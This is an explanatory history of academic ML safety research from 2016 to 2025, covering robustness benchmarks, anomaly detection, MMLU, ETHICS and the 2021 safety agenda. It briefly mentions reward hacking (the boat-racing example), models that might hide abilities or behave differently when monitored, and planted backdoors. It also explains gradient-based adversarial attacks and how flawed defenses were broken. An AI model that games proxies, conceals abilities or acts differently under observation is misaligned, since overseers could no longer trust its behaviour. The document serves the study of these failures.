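# How the academic ML safety program adapted to large language models, 2021 to 2025

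## Robustness research on image classifiers, 2016 to 2020

Machine learning safety is the study of how systems that learn from data go wrong and how to prevent it. One academic branch began with image recognition. In 2016, two years before finishing his bachelor's degree, its best-known member, Dan Hendrycks, published a paper on detecting a classifier's mistakes. He later earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Around 2021 he and a loose group of colleagues turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and brought their methods from image research with them. The ten earliest technical papers on CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page, dated October 2016 to June 2020, are all labeled "Anomaly Detection" or "Robustness".

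An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers collect a training set of pictures that people have already labeled, then adjust the program's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its answers match the labels. A loss function measures how wrong an answer is. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when each parameter moves slightly. Training consists of many small steps, each of which uses the gradient to change the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss.

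Researchers compare classifiers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with known answers and an agreed scoring method. The main benchmark in vision was ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. AlexNet, a 2012 network, mislabels 43.5% of the ImageNet test images, while ResNet-50, a much deeper network that became widely used, mislabels 23.9%.

These figures hold for pictures that resemble the training pictures. Cows tend to stand in green pastures, so a network can score well on "cow" by responding to the grass. A test set of cows in pastures will never expose this shortcut, but a picture of a cow on a beach might. Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ from its training data, and robustness is how well the model keeps working when inputs are unusual, damaged or chosen by an adversary.

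### Damaged pictures and naturally hard ones

Ordinary damage from weather, cameras and file formats is the mildest kind of shift. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of artificial corruption to the ImageNet validation images, including low-light noise, motion blur, frost, fog and JPEG compression. Each type comes in five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. Networks may be trained on clean ImageNet and most other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions because earlier experiments had shown that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not generalize to other blurs. They supplied four extra types of corruption for tuning.

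Fog does more harm than a change in brightness, so raw error rates are hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by AlexNet's errors. For a corruption type *c*, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlexNet's error on fog rises through 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% over the five severities, and a newer network's through 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90%. The sums are 350 and 280, so the newer network has a corruption error of 80%. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

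The newer network's apparent advantage in this example can disappear once accuracy on clean images is taken into account. Suppose its error on clean images is 20%, against 40% for AlexNet. Subtracting the clean error at each severity leaves totals of 180 for the newer network and 150 for AlexNet, a ratio of 120%, so fog raises the newer network's error more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich called this second measure relative mCE, and the real results followed the same pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Most of the apparent progress since AlexNet came from better overall accuracy, while robustness itself had barely improved. Larger networks did improve on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger variant of ResNet, reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

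*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes ImageNet-C for including several noises and blurs but no occlusions, translations or rotations. The criticism is fair for ImageNet-C, but a companion dataset, ImageNet-P, includes sequences in which an image shifts or rotates in tiny steps. On ImageNet-P, a smaller ResNet changed its answer between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time when only the image's scale changed.

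*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether photographs can defeat a good classifier without synthetic damage. The team downloaded large numbers of photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that a pair of ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a second pass for variety left 1,452, and graduate students picked 80 by eye. The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. The team estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly, while a newly trained ResNet-50 labeled 2.17% correctly.

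The filter kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so a low score for ResNet-50 was close to guaranteed, and the 2% figure does not estimate how often networks fail on photographs in general. The more informative result is that DenseNet-121, a different design that played no part in the filtering, also scored about 2%, whereas ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual images of the same 200 classes. The different networks had evidently learned similar shortcuts. Existing remedies helped little. The best technique for altering training pictures raised accuracy to 7.3%, and ten times as much labeled data raised it to 11.41%. Changes in architecture helped more, with accuracy reaching 28.2% for a vision transformer, a newer design that does not use ResNet's convolutions.

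### Detecting what a classifier has never seen

A classifier with ten labels assigns one of them to any input, even an X-ray or a screen of static. Anomaly detection, or out-of-distribution detection, flags such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can take over. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tied the problem to AI safety from the start, with the example of a medical model that makes a confident diagnosis when it should flag a hard case.

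Their method uses a number that every such classifier already produces. The last layer of the network yields one raw score $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into values that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability, the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its top digit an average probability of 91% when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed it random noise. But the same network usually gave real digits an even higher top probability, so the number can still rank inputs in a useful order.

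The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measured the quality of the ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen anomalous one. If three normal inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 and two anomalies score 0.90 and 0.60, the normal input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and the measure does not depend on the alarm threshold. With a classifier of everyday objects (the small-image dataset CIFAR-10), the baseline reached 95% in detecting photographs of scenes. It did worse on text. With a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it reached 80% in detecting tweets and only 61% in detecting weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

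Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their results as a baseline for others to beat. Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported a method that beat it, cutting the share of anomalies mistaken for normal images from 34.7% to 4.3% at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. However, they tuned its settings to each source of anomalies, which is impossible for anomalies that have yet to appear. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes the baseline as "nontrivial to surpass".

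Outlier Exposure was the group's own improvement. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the classifier on its usual task and, at the same time, on a large pile of unrelated data for which the right response is to have no opinion. The objective has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\left[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x'))\right]$$

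The left term is the ordinary classification loss on labeled data. The right term is the cross-entropy *H* between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output on an outlier $x'$, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms (0.5 for images, 1.0 for text). The training outliers came from web images or Wikipedia text, and the test anomalies came from other datasets, so the network could not detect them just by memorizing the training outliers.

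On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%, and the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of anomalies fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Gains on text were as large. The training outliers had to be varied and real. When the team used noisy versions of images instead, the network memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies.

The method also had not scaled to full-size ImageNet, as Hendrycks and colleagues reported in the natural-examples paper. That paper introduced ImageNet-O, 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 labeled them with high confidence. The softmax baseline did no better than chance on this set. Selecting pictures this way biases the test against the baseline, as it does in ImageNet-A, but the three more elaborate detectors the team tried did almost no better.

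### Attacks, defenses and the lesson of 2018

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail, unlike frost or stray inputs, which occur by chance. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as a measure of the average case and adversarial robustness as a measure of the worst case. In the standard setting, the attacker can add any change $\delta$ to the image *x* that is small under some norm, a measure of size. The usual choice is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image. With a bound of $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, no color value changes by more than 8, which people can hardly see.

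A gradient finds such changes quickly. In training, it shows how the loss changes with the parameters; an attacker holds the parameters still and asks how the loss changes with the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

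Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, *y* for the true label and *L* for the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The paper's famous picture, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an invisible change. The method requires white-box access, meaning the attacker can see the weights and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Text consists of separate words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and this delayed the transfer of these attacks to language.

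Adversarial training is the matching defense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defense as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part represents an attacker, who looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer part represents a defender, who picks parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the training program changes each picture in several small gradient steps that increase the loss, pulling the result back inside the bound after each step (projected gradient descent). It then trains the network on the changed pictures with their true labels.

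Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under their strongest attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the protection reduced clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues described their method as providing a guarantee. Mathematically, a small inner maximum (the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause) is a guarantee, but no one can compute it exactly for a deep network. Their evidence that the search came close was empirical. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were very similar. The norm bound is also a limitation because a real attacker need not keep the change invisible, a criticism that became prominent in 2021.

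Other researchers proposed defenses that seemed stronger and needed less computation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. Such a defense makes the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step that has no slope, so gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that still exist.

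Attacks that took account of the defenses broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. One defense, which resized and padded each image at random, fell from a reported 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack to zero. Another, which combined an unusual encoding of pixel values with adversarial training, fell from a reported 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had reduced robustness. The two defenses of the nine that held up were both forms of adversarial training, though the weaker kept only about 15% accuracy, with perturbations limited to half the usual size.

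Athalye and colleagues concluded from this that a defense should be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester builds after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Testing only against older attacks gives little evidence that a defense works. The defender has the harder task, because they must show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker needs only one that does.

Athalye and colleagues' ImageNet tests also used the attack success rate (ASR), which later became the standard measure for attacks on language models. It is the share of attack attempts that produce the failure the attacker wants. If an attacker tries to make a network label 1,000 pictures as particular wrong objects and succeeds with 800, the rate is 80%. The rate depends on what counts as a failure. Athalye and colleagues required the network to give a randomly chosen wrong label for each picture,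 because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman proves little. The rate also depends on $\epsilon$, the limit on how much the attacker may change a picture. A larger $\epsilon$ raises the rate but makes the change easier to see.

### The habits this work left behind

By 2020, researchers in this area routinely released a public dataset with one headline metric and a table of results to which later methods could be added. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that they did this to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". Because their metric, mCE, reduces 75 error rates to a single figure, any laboratory could add its network to what was in effect a leaderboard.

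A method's rank on one robustness benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another, so a single score could overstate or understate its robustness. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3% but raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defense that other researchers had already broken, reduced the flickering of predictions on a small version of ImageNet-P by about 40%.

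Research on attacks and defenses developed together. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited outsiders to attack their networks, and Athalye and colleagues released their attacks along with their own reimplementations of the defenses. This kind of testing is hard to fit into a leaderboard. Unlike a fixed set of frosted and blurred images, an adaptive attack has to be built anew for each defense, and its strength depends on the skill and patience of the person building it. Athalye and colleagues asked defenders to state the bound and the attacker's access exactly, to publish code and weights, and to attack the finished system themselves before claiming anything. When they wrote, complete source code was available for four of the defenses they had studied.

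## The first language-model tests and the 2021 list of unsolved problems

In 2020 the Berkeley group began to test whether language models break in the same ways as image classifiers. A language model first learns to predict words in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers can then fine-tune the model by training it a little longer on labeled examples of one task. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used seven text datasets, split or paired so that the test text differed realistically from the training text. In one case, the team trained models to classify critics' short film reviews as favorable or unfavorable, then tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers.

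The older designs among the thirteen models often did much worse on unfamiliar text. An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, scored over 35% lower on unfamiliar text when rating how similar two sentences are. On the same task, RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, scored slightly higher on unfamiliar text. BERT, another pretrained transformer, learned from transcribed telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It got 81.4% right on telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

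Pretraining also improved anomaly detection. The team gave other kinds of text to classifiers trained on film reviews and tried to tell the two apart using the maximum softmax probability, the group's 2016 baseline. With older models, a threshold that caught 95% of newsgroup posts about motorcycles or space also flagged nearly all ordinary reviews. The pretrained models always beat chance, though Hendrycks and colleagues called their detection "still far from perfect".

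Larger versions of BERT were no more robust than smaller ones, unlike in vision, but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data than BERT, was more robust. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the less robust older models used word vectors trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT was pretrained on roughly 3 billion. The team left adversarial examples out of the study, reasoning that they often have little to do with real-world performance. The advantage of pretraining also does not hold for every kind of shift. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained transformers less robust than the older designs.

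For images the results were more mixed. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) built four test sets from real pictures and used them to test popular remedies, including larger networks, more pretraining data and data augmentation (altering the training pictures). One set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 mislabeled 63.9% of them, against 7.9% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. A larger ResNet reduced the error to 58.7%, combining two augmentation methods reduced it to 53.2%, and pretraining on ten times as much labeled data reduced it only to 62.8%.

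None of the augmentation methods helped much when the country changed. A network trained on North American storefronts from Google Street View misclassified 27.2% of new storefronts from the same region and 56.7% of French ones, and the best augmentation method lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%. Every remedy that helped on the older synthetic benchmark, ImageNet-C, also helped on 1,000 photographs with real blur, although some critics had doubted that gains on synthetic images would carry over.

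Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures cut a large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has a lot of artwork, so the network may already have seen images like the test renditions. A robustness score does not distinguish between a model that has learned to handle distribution shifts and one whose pretraining data was broad enough to include the supposedly unfamiliar images. It had become important to know what a model learns in pretraining, and the group's next benchmarks measured that for language models.

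### Tests of knowledge and moral judgment

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that became known as MMLU. It has 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, medicine and moral disputes. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. A model is given up to five solved examples and then the question, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside only five questions per subject as examples because they assumed that a model would have already learned the material from its pretraining text.

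GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came in four sizes. The three smaller ones, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored 24.9 to 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA had only 11 billion parameters but scored 48.9%, after its developers had fine-tuned it on other question sets. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly from real exam statistics and partly from educated guesses.

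GPT-3's accuracy varied widely by subject, from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could complete a list of the rules for the order of operations but got (1 + 1) × 2 wrong. It was also overconfident, as earlier classifiers had been. When given no solved examples, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy reached 24 percentage points in some subjects.

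Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". By early 2025, leading models scored above 90%, higher than the estimated score for experts. The test could no longer distinguish between the best models, and Hendrycks helped build a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam.

MMLU measures general ability, which a safe and a dangerous model can share. A second benchmark from the same months came closer to a safety question. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, over 130,000 examples that test whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgments. It draws on five traditions:

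- Justice: is a given reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, reasonable?
- Deontology, the ethics of duties and rules: does an excuse cancel a request, and does a duty really belong to a role?
- Virtue ethics: which character trait does a person in a short scene show?
- Utilitarianism, the ethics of well-being: which of two situations is more pleasant?
- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

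The team wanted clear cases, so it had crowd workers relabel the scenarios and threw out those with low agreement. The longer commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the commonsense labels.

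For the utilitarian part, the model learns a function *U* that gives each scenario a single number. If people find scenario $s_1$ more pleasant than $s_2$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores $s_1$ two points above $s_2$, and about 2.13 when it scores $s_1$ two points below. The training labels only need to give the order of the two scenarios, so no one has to assign them point values.

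The best model, a fine-tuned transformer called ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test set and 47.9% on a hard one. To build the hard set, the team filtered out questions that a model could answer from superficial cues, as it had filtered photographs for ImageNet-A. GPT-3, with a few examples and no fine-tuning, scored 39.3% and 32.3%, compared with 24.2% for guessing. RoBERTa's learned utility function also ranked some outcomes oddly. It rated winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as less unpleasant than being in a severe car accident oneself.

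*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested the step from predicting moral judgments to acting on them, using 25 text adventures that the company Infocom published in the 1980s. Students learned the games' old programming language and spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code, marking every morally relevant event. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of one to three, with murder rated three and theft two. On expert routes through the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

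The team then gave a game-playing agent what it called an artificial conscience. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest estimated value $Q(c,a)$ in context *c*, and the conscience subtracts a penalty:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{immoral}}(a) > \tau\right]$$

Here $f_{\text{immoral}}$ is the score from a language model fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the bracket equals one when the score exceeds $\tau$ and zero otherwise. With $\gamma$ set to 10, the penalty effectively bans any action that scores above $\tau$.

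The average immorality score per episode fell 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, and was lower in 22 of the 25 games. The share of each game that the agent completed barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. (The paper's text says 64% and 23 games, but its tables don't support those figures.) When the annotations replaced the language model as judge, the score dropped to 0.13, so most of the remaining immoral behavior came from the model's errors. The stable completion rate is weaker evidence than it seems that the filter doesn't hurt performance, because an agent that finishes under 4% of a game rarely gets far enough for avoiding immoral actions to hinder it much. The filter also evaluates actions by their wording, not their consequences.

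### Four headings and twelve problems

In September 2021, a month before the Jiminy Cricket paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) set out a research agenda. Hendrycks wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, who had helped to break the image defenses of 2018. They defined ML safety research as machine-learning research that helps society benefit more from adopting the technology, and they gave most weight to long-term and long-tail risks. Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare but together hard to avoid, such as a stop sign appearing on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in a traffic officer's hand.

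"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gave three reasons to start safety work early. Designers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early in its development. Methods for checking ordinary software do not carry over to a neural network, whose behavior depends on millions of learned numbers. Competition also tempts companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in two crashes.

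The agenda has four headings. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means identifying them. Alignment means giving systems objectives that match human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely, and systemic safety means reducing dangers in the settings where systems run. An appendix divides the headings into twelve problems and rates each from one to three for importance, neglect and tractability. A one for neglect means the topic is among the ten most studied at leading conferences.

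| Heading | Problem | Example of the work wanted | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Black swans and tail risks | Tests with extreme, unusual events | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | Defenses against visible or unforeseen attacks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Warnings about malfunctions and new kinds of misuse | 3 | 2 | 3 |
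| Monitoring | Representative outputs | Calibrated probabilities, honest statements | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Hidden functionality | Finding planted backdoors and unexpected abilities | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value learning | Models of well-being and fairness | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Translating values into action | Agents that behave morally in games | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alignment | Proxy gaming | Reward functions that an optimizer can't exploit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
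| Alignment | Value clarification | Systems that can reason about ethics | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment | Unintended consequences | Agents that prefer reversible actions | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cybersecurity | Finding and patching insecure code | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Systemic safety | Informed decision-making | Forecasting tools for governments | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hendrycks and colleagues called the ratings a rough sketch and offered little argument for individual scores. Still, they gave the top score for importance to all three monitoring problems but not to either robustness problem. Adversarial robustness, which the image researchers had studied for years, was the only topic rated as crowded.

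The older work still shaped how they described the newer problems. Proxy gaming happens when a system scores well on a stand-in for the real goal, like the boat in a racing game that collected points while going in the wrong direction, catching fire and ramming other boats. If the stand-in is a neural network trained to recognize what people value, an agent that optimizes the network's output hard enough will search for inputs where the network is wrong. An attacker does the same to an image classifier, though the agent needs no malice to do it. So the four wanted researchers to make learned reward functions adversarially robust.

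### Passages that look ahead

Four passages anticipate work that the group and others took up from 2023 on. The first concerns attacks. Most research still assumed an adversary who could change an image only within a small norm bound, and Hendrycks and colleagues advised against focusing too heavily on any one such simplification. A malware writer, for example, only needs to get past the detector and has no reason to keep the program nearly identical to a harmless one. They also asked for defenses against attacks whose form no one knows in advance, and for more attention to black-box attackers. Their examples here are malware and intruder detectors, copyright filters and self-driving cars. They do not mention chatbots in this passage, although elsewhere they predicted that careful prompting might one day make a model produce illegal content or instructions for building bombs.

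The second passage concerns abilities that appear without anyone planning them. GPT-3 had learned some arithmetic as it was scaled up, though no one trained it for that, and its MMLU score similarly jumped between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. Hendrycks and colleagues urged large laboratories to scan new models for hazardous abilities and to test the scanners by planting hidden functions in models. They also wanted methods to make models forget hazardous abilities they already had.

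"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" noted that when a model is made to forget an ability, it might be hard to tell whether the ability is "truly absent and not merely obfuscated or just removed partially". A model that fails a test on some topic may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped showing it. The problem is worse if a model behaves differently under observation. As precedents, the paper cited simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored and cars that Volkswagen designed to get around emissions tests.

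The fourth is a wish for models that "only assert what they believe". Language models in 2021 made up fluent explanations and gave different ones when asked again. They sometimes gave a worse answer when they could have given a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed catching models that contradict themselves, since a model that says two incompatible things can't be reporting one belief. But a model that repeats the same falsehood every time would pass this test, and catching it requires independent evidence of what the model believes. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that researchers would first have to make the idea of a model's "true beliefs" concrete.

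### The 2016 list

Schulman and Steinhardt had already helped write a similar agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and two others. The paper was about accidents and used a household cleaning robot as its running example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) reprints its definition of an accident as a case in which a system that people designed for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results". *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists the five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness to distributional change.

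Three of the five earlier problems have clear successors in the 2021 list. Side effects became unintended consequences, reward hacking became proxy gaming, and distributional change became black swans and tail risks. Scalable oversight (supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money) and safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage) no longer have their own entries. The larger change is that the 2021 list includes harm from people who plant backdoors, misuse models or attack the computers that run them, whereas the earlier problems concerned accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves named two additions, the unplanned abilities of large pretrained models and the hazards of the setting in which people deploy them.

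## Benchmarks and competitions as a way to steer researchers, 2022 and 2023

In 2022 Hendrycks, who was finishing his doctorate, and Thomas Woodside, the first employee of CAIS, proposed Pragmatic AI Safety, a way to draw machine-learning researchers toward safety. In their view, most earlier work on catastrophic risk from AI was mathematical, concerned systems nobody had built, and had produced little. They had a low opinion of peer review in machine learning, but they thought the field was good at solving technical problems once someone had stated them in a form researchers recognized.

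### How a test can set an agenda

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide by Hendrycks that Woodside helped to draft in 2022, opens with the sentence "Metrics drive the ML field." A researcher with a new method has to convince others that it works better than the old one. A benchmark makes this easy because every method gets the same test, small gains are visible, and one team can build on another's result. A goal such as "make models honest" has none of these advantages until someone turns it into a score, usually with a benchmark. Whoever designs the score decides what counts as progress on the problem and can attract people who would never have taken it up for its own sake.

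Hendrycks and Woodside added that datasets last longer than methods. Most language-processing techniques from before BERT had become irrelevant, and most vision techniques from before AlexNet had left almost no trace. They thought someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still in use in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or trained students who became professors.

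The guide's advice is practical:

- The test set should have at least a few thousand examples, so that a gain of one percentage point stands out from chance. (With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points. With 10,000 it is 0.5.)
- The result should be a single number with an obvious floor and ceiling, even if the test covers very different subjects.
- Current models should do badly, and the designer should remove whatever they already solve.
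- The first paper should include a simple baseline and a method that beats it.
- No people should have to judge the answers, because they are slow and expensive.
- The test should not need updating.

MMLU fits this advice well. But nearly all of the advice is about getting a test used, with less about whether the test measures what it is named for. The group's own robustness studies had shown that a good rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good rank on another.

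### Risk analysis and the rule on capabilities

Most machine-learning researchers had no practice in arguing about catastrophes. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offered them a vocabulary from safety engineering. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They split any risk into three parts:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

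The multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Three of the four headings from 2021 address one part each: alignment reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. The fourth, systemic safety, affects all three.

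Hendrycks and Mazeika also measured reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine makes failure ten times rarer. If a catastrophe strikes at random at a constant rate, one more nine also makes the average wait for it ten times longer. On this view, partial improvements are worth a great deal, and a safety method doesn't need to come with a proof that nothing can go wrong.

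The analysis also led to a rule for judging improvements in safety scores. The easiest way to raise a safety score is often to build a better model overall. More accurate ImageNet classifiers, for instance, tend to be better at detecting anomalies. If model B beat model A only on the safety score, while model C beat it on both safety and general ability, Hendrycks and Mazeika regarded B as the clearer gain. A more capable model may avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage or serve a malicious user better. They called the rise in general ability that comes with safety work a capabilities externality, and they advised safety researchers to keep it small because other researchers were already advancing capabilities without their help.

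They asked authors to check this by first measuring how much a method improves its safety metric, such as the AUROC for anomaly detection, and then measuring its effect on a measure of general ability, such as ImageNet accuracy or the reward in Atari games. In anomaly detection, a method passes if it raises the AUROC above what the trend predicts for a model of the same accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside read the trend as reaching only about 88% AUROC even for a classifier with perfect accuracy, so better classifiers alone would not solve the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "safety-capabilities ratio" figuratively for what they wanted to raise, and gave no formula for it.

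Their paper ends with the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for authors to complete about their own work. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Authors must say how the work improves safety more than capabilities, and name a way it speeds up capabilities or brings the risk closer. They must also state whether it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study, whether it serves general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency, and whether intelligence or education strongly predicts how well people perform the skill being studied.

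Hendrycks and Mazeika's sample sheets show how the rule works in practice. Adversarial training passes easily, since it makes image classifiers less accurate and more expensive to train. For the same reason, they ticked the question on competitive pressure and acknowledged that most real image classifiers do without adversarial training. A method that reduces performance satisfies the rule but gives companies a reason not to adopt it. On the sheet for the Jiminy Cricket games, they disclosed that the team had sped up a popular software library for running language models. This helped capabilities research, but they judged the contribution too minor to tick the box. Authors assess their own work on these sheets, and nobody verifies their answers.

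The rule also cast doubt on a popular alignment technique, training language models on users' preferences. Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that users prefer smarter models, so this training makes models more capable in general. They suggested modeling lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead. They also applied the rule to truthfulness, dividing it into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advised safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

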